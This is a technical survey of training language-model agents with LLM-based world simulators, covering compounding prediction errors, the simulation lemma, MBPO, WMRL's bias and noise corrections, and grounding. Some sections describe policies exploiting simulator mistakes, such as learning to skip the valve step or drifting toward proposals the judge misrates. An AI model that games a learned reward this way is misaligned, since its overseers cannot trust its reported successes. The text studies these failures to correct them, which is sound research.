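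If a simulator predicts each step correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, then an n-step rollout has probability pⁿ of containing no errors. At 99% accuracy per step, about 74% of 30-step rollouts are error-free (0.99³⁰). At 79% accuracy, about 9% of 10-step rollouts are error-free (0.79¹⁰).

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues measured how much such errors matter. They let an agent attempt a task inside the simulator, then replayed its commands in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when acting directly in the real environment. The table gives the results for their Qwen2.5-7B simulator, based on average success rates for seven agents.

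| Environment | Correct single steps | Error-free ten-step rollouts, if errors are independent | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.87% | 98.7% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.60% | 86.8% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.60% | 3.1% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.05% | 9.5% | 0.67 |

In TextWorld, almost every ten-step rollout should contain a mismatch, yet the replays succeeded nearly as often as direct play. Many mismatches are only differences in wording. Others concern things the agent doesn't need, which is why BehR rewards a prediction for its effect on the next action rather than for its text. A real error can also be harmless. If the simulator describes an open drawer as closed after the agent has taken the mug out, the remaining commands still work.

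The ratio is also a looser measure than the share of error-free rollouts. It compares success rates, so a simulator's errors on tasks the agent would have failed anyway don't lower it. It can also stay high when many simulated successes are false. In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 50.0% of simulated tasks but only 36.6% of replays. Its consistency ratio was still 0.99, because its success rate in the real environment was 36.8%. A policy trained on this simulator's output would have been rewarded for many attempts that don't work.

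WebShop's low ratio has a different cause. On average, the agents succeeded in 21.8% of simulated tasks and 20.1% of replays, compared with 30.2% in the real shop. Most of the shortfall therefore arose in the simulator, which often failed to offer a product that met the customer's request. In training, this would waste attempts more often than reward bad ones. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

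A simulator's accuracy also depends on which agent uses it. Li and colleagues trained theirs on trajectories from GPT-4o, and it was less reliable for weaker agents, which take actions that GPT-4o rarely takes. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, they compared training on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o with training on 1,000 from each of four agents. The mixture raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four. This matters in reinforcement learning because a policy usually starts out weak and keeps changing.

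### The steps that decide success

Real prediction errors tend to cluster on particular steps of a task, rather than spreading evenly as independent errors would. For example, a simulator of the mug game that lacks the valve rule can correctly predict the results of seven of the eight commands and still predict success for a solution that always fails.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed*, found the same pattern in 31 text games, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as simulators. They wrote a program to solve each game and ran the first part of its solution in the real game. The simulator then predicted the results of the remaining actions, and they checked whether it predicted the correct final score and the player's win. Accuracy fell as the simulated share of the solution grew from a quarter to the whole,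 as one would expect from compounding errors. But longer games weren't necessarily harder. GPT-4o did well on some long games with familiar rules and badly on others that required scientific knowledge.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues asked the models which actions to take at each step of a correct solution. GPT-4o usually included the right action among ten suggestions, out of hundreds available. But accuracy was extremely low at a few key steps, which an average over all steps hides. These steps affected a game's difficulty more than its length did.

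Better predictions can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose two actions have true values of 80 and 100. A model that predicts 10 and 200 ranks them correctly, while one that predicts 92 and 90 ranks them in the wrong order, even though it is much closer on both values. This is a reason to test simulators on the choices an agent has to make, as Yang and colleagues propose.

Their test included only correct solutions, so it measures how often a simulator rejects a good solution but not how often it accepts a bad one. Training a policy requires knowing both rates, and false acceptances are the more dangerous error.

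### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the difference between a policy's return in a simulator and its return in the real environment. Chen and colleagues prove a version of it as a step towards DreamGym's bound, and both use ε_R and ε_P, the simulator's largest errors in any reward and in the next-state probabilities. They measure ε_P by total variation distance. If this distance is 0.01, one can pair real and simulated next states so that they differ in only 1% of cases.

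Call the largest gap between real and simulated returns, from any starting state, D. The gap has three sources:

- The next reward may be wrong, which adds at most ε_R.
- The next state may be wrong. This adds at most 2γV_max ε_P, where V_max is the largest possible return.
- Even if the next state is right, later steps can still go wrong. This adds at most γD, since the same situation starts again one step later.

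So D ≤ ε_R + 2γV_max ε_P + γD. Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives

D ≤ (ε_R + 2γV_max ε_P) / (1 − γ)

If the agent can earn a reward of up to R_max at every step, V_max is R_max / (1 − γ), and the limit becomes

D ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²

The effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon. The effect of transition errors grows with the square of the horizon, because a wrong state can occur at any step and distort all the rewards after it. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the transition-error term by 110.

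Most language-model agents receive a single reward of 1 at the end of a task. V_max is then 1, so the transition term grows only in proportion to the horizon. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, it is 0.18 instead of 1.8. The factor of 2 is also unnecessary when returns can't be negative, which reduces the limit to 0.09. This is close to the 9.6% calculated above for the share of ten-step rollouts that contain an error at 99% accuracy.

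DreamGym's policy-improvement bound applies the lemma once to the old policy and once to the new one. In a task with a single final reward, its error term is therefore 20ε_R + 36ε_P, with a coefficient on ε_P one tenth as large as in the general formula. An improvement guarantee is then possible in principle, but with ε_P = 0.01 and no reward error, it would require the simulated gain to exceed 0.36 plus the penalty for changing the policy.

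But that penalty is large. With γ = 0.9 it is 360δ, where δ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies in any state. Even with δ = 0.001 it adds another 0.36, and training consists of many updates. PPO and GRPO also discourage only the average change across states, so they don't limit the largest change.

ε_P is an even bigger obstacle because it is defined as the worst error over all states and actions. If the simulator always gets "wash mug" wrong while the valve is shut, ε_P is 1 and the bound is useless, no matter how good the other predictions are.

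### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound based on quantities that are easier to measure. Its model error is averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits, so it can be estimated from held-out data. But the bound then needs an extra term for how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data. The bound still grows with the square of the effective horizon if the simulator runs whole tasks from the beginning.

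Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), avoids long rollouts. It works as follows:

1. The policy acts in the real environment, and MBPO stores the transitions.
2. MBPO trains several small networks on the stored transitions to predict the next state and reward.
3. It picks real states at random from the store. From each one, the current policy takes k steps in the model, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step.
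4. SAC, the off-policy algorithm that DICL-SAC also uses, trains the policy on these short rollouts, with 20 to 40 updates for every real step.

A task can last 1,000 steps while no prediction is more than k steps from a real state. Dyna corresponds to k = 1.

The theory also indicates when simulated steps are worth taking. With a little algebra, one version of the bound becomes

real return ≥ simulated return − 2r_max [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

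where r_max is the largest reward, ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since the data was collected, and ε_m is the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. Longer rollouts reduce the first term because they show what the new policy does, but they increase the second because each step adds model error. Going from k = 0 to k = 1 reduces the first term by ε_π / (1 − γ) and raises the second by ε_m / (1 − γ), so the first simulated step improves the bound only if ε_m is smaller than ε_π. With γ = 0.9, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, the best length is seven steps.

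Janner and colleagues first derived a more cautious version, which assumes that the model's error rises by 2ε_π when the policy changes. Under that assumption, the first simulated step always does more harm than good, so the best choice is not to use the model at all. They justified using it by measuring how the error actually grows, and found that models trained on more data were less sensitive to changes in the policy.

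In experiments, MBPO learned a simulated four-legged robot task as well in 300,000 real steps as SAC did in 3 million. On Hopper, gradually increasing the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps worked best, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still fairly accurate, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for learning. In more recent practice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated transitions often outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times, but the real ones remain essential for anchoring training.

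DynaWeb similarly starts simulated attempts of up to five steps from random points in recordings. This is easy with a text simulator because the recorded history goes straight into the prompt. The reward is harder to handle. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that the shortest rollouts can make a policy short-sighted if it optimises only the rewards inside them. SAC avoids this with a critic, which GRPO lacks. In the mug game, all two-step rollouts from the starting state earn 0, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Short rollouts would be useful only from states near the end of the task, such as standing in the hall with a clean mug.

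A fixed rollout length is also wasteful if the model is accurate only in some places. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the rollouts accordingly. For an LLM simulator, this approach would require an uncertainty estimate that is high when the model is about to apply the wrong rule, but an LLM can assign high confidence to a wrong rule, such as that taps work in an environment where they don't.

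### How a policy finds the simulator's mistakes

Training reinforces false successes along with real ones, so the false ones become more common. Random errors would only slow training down if their frequency stayed the same.

GRPO can amplify even a rare simulator error. Suppose seven of eight attempts at the mug task fail. The eighth skips the valve, but the simulator still describes the mug as clean and gives a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the false success gets an advantage of +2.65. If two attempts had succeeded, each would have received +1.73. After the update, the policy skips the valve more often, which produces more false successes to learn from.

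Janner and colleagues found little sign that the policy exploited model errors in MBPO. On Hopper, the policy's simulated and real returns were closely correlated, and the model generally tended to underestimate returns. They suggest that short rollouts give the policy fewer chances to exploit errors. Most language-model agents don't have this protection, because they train on whole attempts with a predicted reward at the end.

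Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an example of that case in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how other language models are trained, such as a different optimizer. Testing one proposal can take about 45 GPU-hours, so they used GPT-6 Sol, with its weights fixed, to predict the benefit of each one after reading 100 records of real experiments. The predicted benefit served as Qwen's reward.

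With these records alone, the predictions were good at first but later became harmful. Lin and colleagues ran real tests of some of the policy's proposals and found that the cosine similarity between the predicted and true advantages fell from 0.69 at training step 16 to −0.42 at step 128. A negative value means that the predicted rewards pushed the policy more towards worse proposals than towards better ones. When ranking two proposals, GPT-6 Sol was right 72% of the time at first and 37% at the end, which is worse than guessing.

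For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that a change to the optimizer of NanoChat, a small language model, would bring an improvement of 0.7 to 1.25, but the actual result was a decline of 1.46. By step 64, the share of NanoChat training proposals containing this change had risen from 30% to 79%. The policy had moved toward proposals that GPT-6 Sol misjudged, though GPT-6 Sol itself had not become a worse predictor.

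### WMRL: separating bias from noise

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), at the University of Illinois and Amazon, developed World Model RL (WMRL) for a similar problem. Their agents write machine-learning programs for data-science competitions on Kaggle. The reward is the leaderboard percentile that a program's results would reach. Running one program can take up to 20 minutes on a GPU, whereas a language model can assess many programs at once.

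WMRL prompts a copy of the agent's original model to predict the result, and this copy doesn't change during training. The copy makes eight checks, such as whether the program refers to a file that doesn't exist and whether it will finish in time, and WMRL combines them into a score. Because the copy is no stronger than the agent, the agent can't improve simply by learning from a better model.

**Which errors matter.** Yang and colleagues write the predicted score as

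r̂ = r + b + ξ

where r is the true score, b is the bias, which would remain if one averaged many predictions for the same program, and ξ is random noise with an average of zero. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Take four programs with true scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows the advantage of each one.

| Scores used for training | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
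|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| All 0.2 too high: 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Only the worst 0.5 too high: 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | +0.075 | −0.225 | −0.025 | +0.175 |

A constant bias has no effect, because it raises the mean by the same amount as each score. Adding 0.5 to the worst program's score alone makes its advantage positive and turns the third program's advantage negative, even though the third program is better than average. A simulator can therefore overestimate every score by the same amount and still be useful for training, but overestimating one kind of bad answer is harmful.

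**The convergence bound.** With predicted scores alone, Yang and colleagues prove that after T updates the expected gap between the policy and the best possible one is at most

(1 − ημ/4)ᵀ Δ₀ + (32M²/μ) B² + (4Lη/μ) V_WM

Δ₀ is the initial gap, η is the step size, and B is the largest bias. V_WM is the variance of the gradient from one group of attempts, and it increases with the noise. M, L and μ are constants that describe the policy and the objective. The first term shrinks to zero with training, and a smaller step size reduces the third. Neither more training nor a smaller step size reduces the second term, which comes from bias, so the bound cannot guarantee a gap smaller than that term.

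The bound overstates the effect of constant bias, which it includes in B even though such bias cancels. It is also too optimistic about training, because it assumes that the policy can't get stuck at a suboptimal solution, an assumption that is unlikely to hold for a language model. The bound is useful mainly because it shows that bias and noise need different remedies.

Both remedies use real results. In each training step, WMRL also runs the programs in at least one of the eight groups. These anchor groups make up about 10% of groups overall.

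**Recalibration against bias.** WMRL collects pairs of predicted and true scores from the anchor groups. It then fits a curve to correct the predictions using isotonic regression, which minimizes the squared error while ensuring that a higher prediction never gets a lower corrected score. WMRL first fits the curve once it has 200 pairs and refits it after every 64 new ones.

In the last row of the table, the predictions are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the true scores are 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. The curve can't fall from 0.6 to 0.2, so it gives both programs the average, 0.4. The corrected scores are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, with advantages of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.3. The worst program no longer benefits from the error, but it still ties with two better ones.

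In this example, the curve was fitted to data that included the error. In practice, it averages over many programs. If most programs with a predicted score of 0.7 have a true score of about 0.7, the curve leaves that prediction almost unchanged, and the bad program keeps its inflated score.

**Weighting against noise.** The two kinds of group provide separate estimates of the same gradient. Combining them with weights inversely proportional to their variances gives the least noisy result. If predicted scores make a group's gradient ρ times as variable as real scores do, the combined gradient is

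g = (ρ g_real + g_pred) / (ρ n_real + n_pred)

where g_real and g_pred are sums over the groups of each kind, and n_real and n_pred are the numbers of groups. With one anchor group out of eight and ρ = 2, the anchor group gets 2/9 of the weight, or 22%, compared with 12.5% under equal weighting.

WMRL estimates ρ as 1 + e²/e₀², where e² is the current mean squared error of the corrected scores and e₀² is its value at the end of a warm-up period. At the end of the warm-up, ρ is therefore always 2, whether the predictions are good or bad, and it rises above 2 only if they get worse. WMRL also caps ρ at 4, which gives a single anchor group at most 36% of the weight. These details cast doubt on Yang and colleagues' claim that training falls back towards ordinary GRPO if the predictions are poor.

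Yang and colleagues prove that, with both remedies, the bias term shrinks during training and the variance term is smaller than with either kind of group alone. The proof assumes that the bias never reverses the order of two true scores and that the relationship between true and predicted scores stays the same throughout training. A policy that exploits a particular mistake violates both assumptions.

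### What WMRL achieved

Yang and colleagues trained agents on 45 competitions from MLE-Dojo, then tested them on 14 larger competitions from the same collection and on 60 tasks from DSBench, another set of data-science problems. The scores are average leaderboard percentiles.

| Agent and training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | – | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| GRPO with real runs | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
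| Predicted scores only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
| WMRL | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| GRPO with real runs | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predicted scores only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| WMRL | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Ordinary GRPO used 3.1 times as much computation as WMRL with the smaller agent and 3.4 times as much with the larger one. Nearly all of WMRL's reduction comes from replacing real runs with predictions. The corrections add only about 6% to the computation needed to train on predictions alone.

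On MLE-Dojo, uncorrected predictions produced about 70% of the improvement that GRPO achieved with real runs. Mixing in the real scores, without either correction, helped a little but left both agents behind ordinary GRPO on both benchmarks. Adding weighting to this mixture raised scores by 0.9 to 1.7 points, adding recalibration raised them by 2.2 to 2.8, and adding both raised them by 2.9 to 4.8. The larger gain from recalibration fits the theory, in which bias does more lasting damage than noise.

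The theory doesn't explain why WMRL beat training on real scores, since WMRL should at best match it. WMRL led by 1.2 to 3.1 points, and the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The evidence that WMRL matches ordinary GRPO at about a third of the cost is much stronger than the evidence that it does better.

Yang and colleagues also applied the corrections to a simulated robot arm, where overall success was 41.2%, compared with 38.3% for GRPO. A vision-language model estimated the robot's progress from images of attempts the policy had carried out. The model supplied more detailed rewards but didn't replace any interaction with the environment.

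The competition tasks also test compounding error only mildly, because an agent has at most four turns. WMRL corrects the score at the end of an attempt, but it doesn't correct earlier mistakes, such as a wrong error message in the second turn that leads the agent to try to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

### Correcting particular mistakes

Recalibration gives the same corrected score to all programs with the same predicted score, which makes it a poor fit for tasks with rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose 70% of simulated successes in the mug game would really succeed, as would 5% of simulated failures. The recalibration curve then replaces 1 with 0.7 and 0 with 0.05. But a false success still gets the same score as a real one, and if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages don't change.

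Lin and colleagues' method, LM2LM, can correct one kind of answer without affecting others. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, they carry out the current policy's highest-rated proposals and add the results to the records that GPT-6 Sol reads. In the mug game, this would be like adding a note to the prompt that washing the mug with the valve shut left it dirty. After the first update, the share of NanoChat proposals with the harmful optimizer change fell to 8%. The similarity between predicted and real advantages stayed between 0.50 and 0.71.

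The choice of proposals to test appears to matter a lot. All three versions below used 200 real experiments. The gain is the average reduction in the target model's prediction error, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| How Lin and colleagues chose the second 100 experiments | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The current policy's highest-rated proposals, in three rounds | 17.06 |
| Random proposals, before training | 14.76 |
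| Random proposals from the current policy, in three rounds | 10.84 |

Testing the highest-rated proposals makes sense because the next updates will reinforce them, so overestimating them does the most damage. It is harder to explain why random proposals from the current policy, which should be more relevant, did worse than random proposals from before training. Lin and colleagues suggest that random selection can miss the important errors or add misleading records. Variation between training runs could also explain part of the difference.

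WMRL runs whole groups regardless of their predicted scores, so its sample is fair for estimating average bias and noise. LM2LM's deliberately one-sided sample would be unsuitable for those estimates, but it reveals exploited mistakes sooner. The two methods could be combined by choosing some real runs at random and others for their high predicted scores. Records help only if the language model detects that a new proposal resembles an old failure.

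## Why general knowledge does not fit a particular environment

Grounding means tying a simulator's predictions to the rules, contents and current state of one environment. It fails for several reasons, which need different remedies. One sentence in the prompt can correct a simulator that describes the mug as clean while the valve is shut, because the simulator is missing a rule. A simulator that lists products a shop doesn't sell needs the shop's catalogue, which won't fit in a sentence.

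| Cause | Example | What the simulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules that differ from common sense | The tap runs only after the player opens a valve | The rule |
| Hidden state missing from the prompt | The mug is in the drawer today | The starting state |
| Facts the model cannot know | Which mugs a shop has in stock | Real observations, or tasks that don't depend on such facts |
| State too large for the prompt | One customer's order among millions of records | A way to look things up |
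| Actions unlike those in the training data | A beginner tries to wash a mug that is still in the drawer | Recordings of more kinds of behaviour |

### What GPT-4 got wrong, and what has changed

Wang and colleagues were the first to measure how well a language model can directly simulate text games. They gave GPT-4 the complete state of the game in the prompt, so hidden state can't explain its errors. Even when the prompt also included the rules, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the steps that changed the state.

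GPT-4 handled most simple on-off properties well. Its mistakes were mainly in values it had to work out, such as the temperature of bath water or the aperture of a camera. When it had to predict both an action's direct effect and the changes that followed in a single answer, it also tended to miss some later changes, including ones it got right when asked about them separately.

Four members of Wang's team tried the task themselves, on the five games where GPT-4 was weakest at predicting direct effects. They got 80% of the steps right and GPT-4 got 49%, but they had chosen the steps so that GPT-4 would get about half right. Wang and colleagues concluded that language models were not yet reliable simulators, because even at GPT-4's best accuracy fewer than 1% of ten-step rollouts would be free of errors.

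Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested next-state prediction in 35 games. In six of them, including Reversi and two versions of Bomberman, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the complete next state correctly 80% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 35% for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's Reversi predictions averaged 0.82 in similarity to the correct states, on a scale from 0 to 1, but none was completely right.

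These are not Wang and colleagues' games, so the scores are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues later used Wang and colleagues' games, but with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Still, the results suggest that strong models can now apply rules accurately when they have both the rules and the state. But better reasoning does not help a model deduce a rule that someone invented for one house, or the contents of a closed drawer.

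### Local rules that contradict common sense

When Wang and colleagues removed the rules from the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 70.8% at predicting the direct effects of actions, and from 38.6% to 24.4% at predicting the changes that followed on their own. The name of a command often reveals its direct effect, but what happens next depends more on the game's code.

These games mostly follow ordinary physics, but *Mars* (2024) introduces an environment designed to violate common sense. It modifies Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, by changing the terrain, the rules of survival, or what the player needs to make things. For example, cows shoot arrows in some of its worlds.

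*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports how different agents did in these worlds. The reward mainly counts the achievements an agent unlocks. ReAct, a language-model agent that reasons before each action, earned 7.7 in the unmodified game and 0.7 when all three kinds of change applied, a fall of 91%. Some of this fall is because the changed world is harder, as even DreamerV3, which learns each world from scratch, fell by 56%, from 11.5 to 5.1. ReAct's false assumptions probably explain much of the difference between the two falls, although DreamerV3 also had a million steps of practice in each world.

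One remedy is to learn the missing rules from experience. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *WALL-E*, do this without changing the language model's weights:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, and the language model predicts whether each action will succeed.
2. A language model reads the real trajectories, proposes rules that explain them, and revises or drops older rules that conflict with them.
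3. It translates each rule into a short program.
4. An ordinary program discards rules that make wrong predictions, then selects a small set that corrects as many of the simulator's errors as possible.

In the mug game, one rule might be that "wash mug" fails if the valve is shut. When a rule contradicts the language model's prediction, the rule overrides it. The rule also provides the agent with an explanation and a suggestion, such as opening the valve first.

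The selection in step 4 is greedy. Suppose the language model has made four errors. Rule A corrects errors 1, 2 and 3, rule B corrects 3 and 4, and rule C corrects 2 and 3. WALL-E picks A, which corrects the most errors, and then B, which corrects the one that remains. It drops C because A already corrects errors 2 and 3. Without this selection step, WALL-E 2.0's average reward in Mars was 1.5, which is worse than using no simulator.

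Predicting only whether an action will succeed is much easier than writing out the next state. This is enough in these games because a successful action has a known effect. For example, crafting a table always adds one table and uses up the same materials.

The table compares agents with and without a simulator and learned rules. The Mars figures are averages over all its worlds.

| | Minecraft success | Mars reward |
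|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 37% | 3.6 |
| Agent with an ordinary LLM simulator | 38% | 3.8 |
| Agent with learned rules, no simulator | 61% | 5.5 |
| Agent with a simulator that uses the rules | 69% | 6.7 |
| Rules in both agent and simulator | 67% | 6.3 |

A simulator with only general knowledge hardly helped, probably because it shared the agent's mistaken assumptions. The learned rules corrected 92.3% of the simulator's initial errors in Mars. But giving the rules directly to the agent produced three quarters of the improvement in Minecraft and about 60% in Mars. The simulator's additional gain in Minecraft came mostly from gold-level tasks, where success rose from 33% to 69%.

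The method works less well when several things change at once. With all three changes, WALL-E 2.0 earned a reward of only 1.3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its rules suit individual mechanics but can't fully describe how several mechanics interact.

WALL-E 2.0 also records where the agent has seen each object and what each item requires. Without these records, its average reward in Mars fell from 6.7 to 5.1, so rules alone are not enough when the agent can see only part of the world.

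### Hidden state that the prompt omits

A simulator without information about where the mug is can't reliably predict what the player will find in the cupboard. This need not matter for training. If the mug is in the cupboard in half of the simulated games and in the drawer in the other half, a policy trained on many games will learn to look in both places. But people usually keep mugs in cupboards, so a language model may put the mug there almost every time. The policy would then never learn to open the drawer, and would fail in the half of real games where the mug is in the drawer. A few lines of code can prevent this by choosing the location at random and adding it to the prompt.

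Office software and online services hide much more, including database contents, permissions, and whether a service is working. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team trained agents in simulations of such tools with and without detailed instructions, then tested them on real tools. The simulator was the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model, and the agent was a separate model with 35 billion parameters.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
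|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| In the simulator, without detailed instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| In the simulator, with detailed instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

The Qwen Team built its prompts from recordings of successful real tool use. The prompts describe the tools, summarise the hidden state and specify how the simulator should respond at each turn. The team concludes that training without these detailed instructions failed because the simulator had too little grounding.

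The evidence for this is mixed. The Tool Decathlon percentages are consistent with a test of 108 tasks, in which case the fall would be one task and the rise would be four. The gain on MCPMark is more convincing, at about 16 of its 127 tasks, although success on GitHub tasks did not change.

The detailed instructions grounded the simulation by specifying the state that a successful attempt should produce. They also made the tasks harder by telling the simulator to inject errors and withhold intermediate results. Training a third agent with the full state but no added difficulties would show which of the two mattered more.

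In a related experiment, the Qwen Team trained an agent in 4,000 simulated environments for OpenClaw, an agent platform for everyday digital work. They took each environment's starting state, including the installed applications and file layout, from a small set of real recordings and varied the details. Training raised the agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. When a general model, Qwen3.6-Plus, was the simulator instead, the scores after training were 66.7 and 47.8. The simulator therefore had to be good at predicting what would happen next, as well as having the starting state.

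### Facts that the model cannot know

A developer can write the contents of a drawer into a prompt, but a shop's stock or today's search results are available only from the shop or the search engine. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues raised GPT-4o's consistency ratio in WebShop from 56% to nearly 100% by starting each rollout from real search results.

This is a form of anchoring. Once the simulator has a real list of products, it no longer has to invent the ones the agent chooses between. Real observations like this list correct what the agent reads, while WMRL uses real scores to correct only the reward.

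The improvement is large, but Li and colleagues report it for only one agent in one environment. Each rollout also requires a query to the real shop, and the simulator has to invent the results of any later search. Anchoring therefore works best when most of the unknown facts appear in the first observation.

Search engines are harder to anchor because an agent may send many queries in one task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* avoids this problem by training search agents on facts that are not meant to match reality. The Qwen Team created 1,000 fictional environments, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. One contains a 2029 smartphone ranking with real brand names and invented models.

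To build an environment, the team collects documents about a subject, designs a database from them, and has a language model fill it with invented facts. The team then queries the database for correct answers and writes questions to match. During training, the simulator generates search results and web pages that fit these facts.

The simulator's output can still contradict its database, but it can't be wrong about the real world. The agent has to search, because the answers aren't in its pretraining data. It also doesn't learn false claims about real events, as it might if the simulator imitated a real search engine.

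The agents were better at real searches after this training. On WideSearch, where an agent fills in tables with information from the web, the 35-billion-parameter agent's item-level F1 score rose from 34.0 to 50.3, and the 397-billion-parameter agent's rose from 70.1 to 74.0.

The Qwen Team also compared the smaller agent with one trained on a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in the invented worlds reached 50.3, and the one trained on live search reached 45.6. However, the team had made the simulated search results harder to use by instructing the simulator to "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open pages to find complete answers.

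In the invented worlds, the average number of times the agent opened a page rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per attempt. With live search it fell to 1.5, because the real summaries often contained enough information. Opening pages is useful in WideSearch, which rewards complete tables.

The comparison therefore shows that practice with less informative search results can help, but not that a simulated search engine is better than a real one. The agents must also have trained on different questions, since a live engine can't find invented facts. A fairer test would shorten the live engine's summaries so that both agents had to open pages.

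### State too large for the prompt

Sometimes the facts are available, but there are too many of them. The simulator in *Agentic World Modeling* can make up to six read-only requests to the real system before each prediction, such as listing files, reading a record or running an approved query. If the predicted response is long, the simulator can write a Python program that builds it from the retrieved data, which avoids copying errors.

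Looking things up one at a time can require far fewer requests than choosing them all in advance. Suppose a customer record leads to an account, the account to a policy, and the policy to an exception. If each lookup leads to one of ten possible records, there are 10³, or 1,000, possible paths. Li and colleagues prove that for D lookups with K possibilities each, a simulator that reads step by step needs at most D + 1 requests. One that chooses everything beforehand needs at least

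(1 − δ − 1/β) Kᴰ

where δ is the acceptable probability of error and β is the number of bits in the final piece of information. With D = 3, K = 10, δ = 0.1 and β = 10, this is 4 requests compared with at least 800. The advantage would be smaller if one database query could follow the whole chain.

To test the method, Li and colleagues had an agent make several attempts at a task in the simulator, select the most promising one, and carry it out in the real environment. The table shows success rates when the agent made only one attempt. The agent was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in every case.

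| Simulator | Retail customer service | AppWorld, easiest level | OfficeBench, two applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, as in Simia | 7.0% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 36.8% | 17.8% | 43.2% |
| With lookups | 63.2% | 40.3% | 62.1% |

Averaged over all models, tasks and numbers of attempts, lookups raised success by 40.07 percentage points compared with the Simia-style simulator and by 12.36 points compared with Qwen-AgentWorld. A stronger model didn't make up for missing information. When GPT-5.4 was both agent and simulator, it succeeded in 5.3% of the retail tasks without lookups and in 49.1% with them.

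The lookups show the real system as it was before the simulated attempt began. If the agent cancels an order in the simulation, the real database still lists it as active, so the simulator must track the change itself. It also can't look up what doesn't exist yet, such as a customer's reply to an offer. Because Li and colleagues used their simulator to choose between attempts, it is unknown how well a policy would learn from it.

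### Actions unlike those in the training data

Fine-tuning teaches a simulator how one environment responds, but it can also damage abilities the model already had. *StateCraft* (2026), a system that adds state tracking to video world models, reports that fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, raised its accuracy on familiar navigation tasks from 48% to 86%. But its accuracy fell from 100% to zero on unfamiliar operations, such as deleting all files that start with a certain letter, and from 83% to 18% on unfamiliar games. The original model was prompted with a few examples, so prompting can be safer than fine-tuning when a policy is likely to try new actions. A model this small may forget more than a larger one would.

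Fine-tuned simulators seem to handle new places better than new agent behaviour. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues tested their ALFWorld simulator on new room layouts and new types of room, and the agents' success rates stayed close to those in the real game. In SciWorld, GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio was only 0.49 when the simulator's training data came from GPT-4o alone. Adding data from other agents raised it to 0.81.

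That mixture of recordings from four agents did not help every agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.82, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.87 to 0.75, even though Claude was one of the agents in the mixture. The total number of recordings stayed the same, so the mixture had fewer examples of GPT-4o's behaviour.

The next table shows averages for the four agents whose behaviour was in neither training set. In the real environment, they succeeded in 37.2% of tasks.

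| | GPT-4o recordings only | Recordings from four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the simulator | 25.9% | 43.5% |
| Success when replayed in the real environment | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| Consistency ratio | 0.83 | 0.91 |

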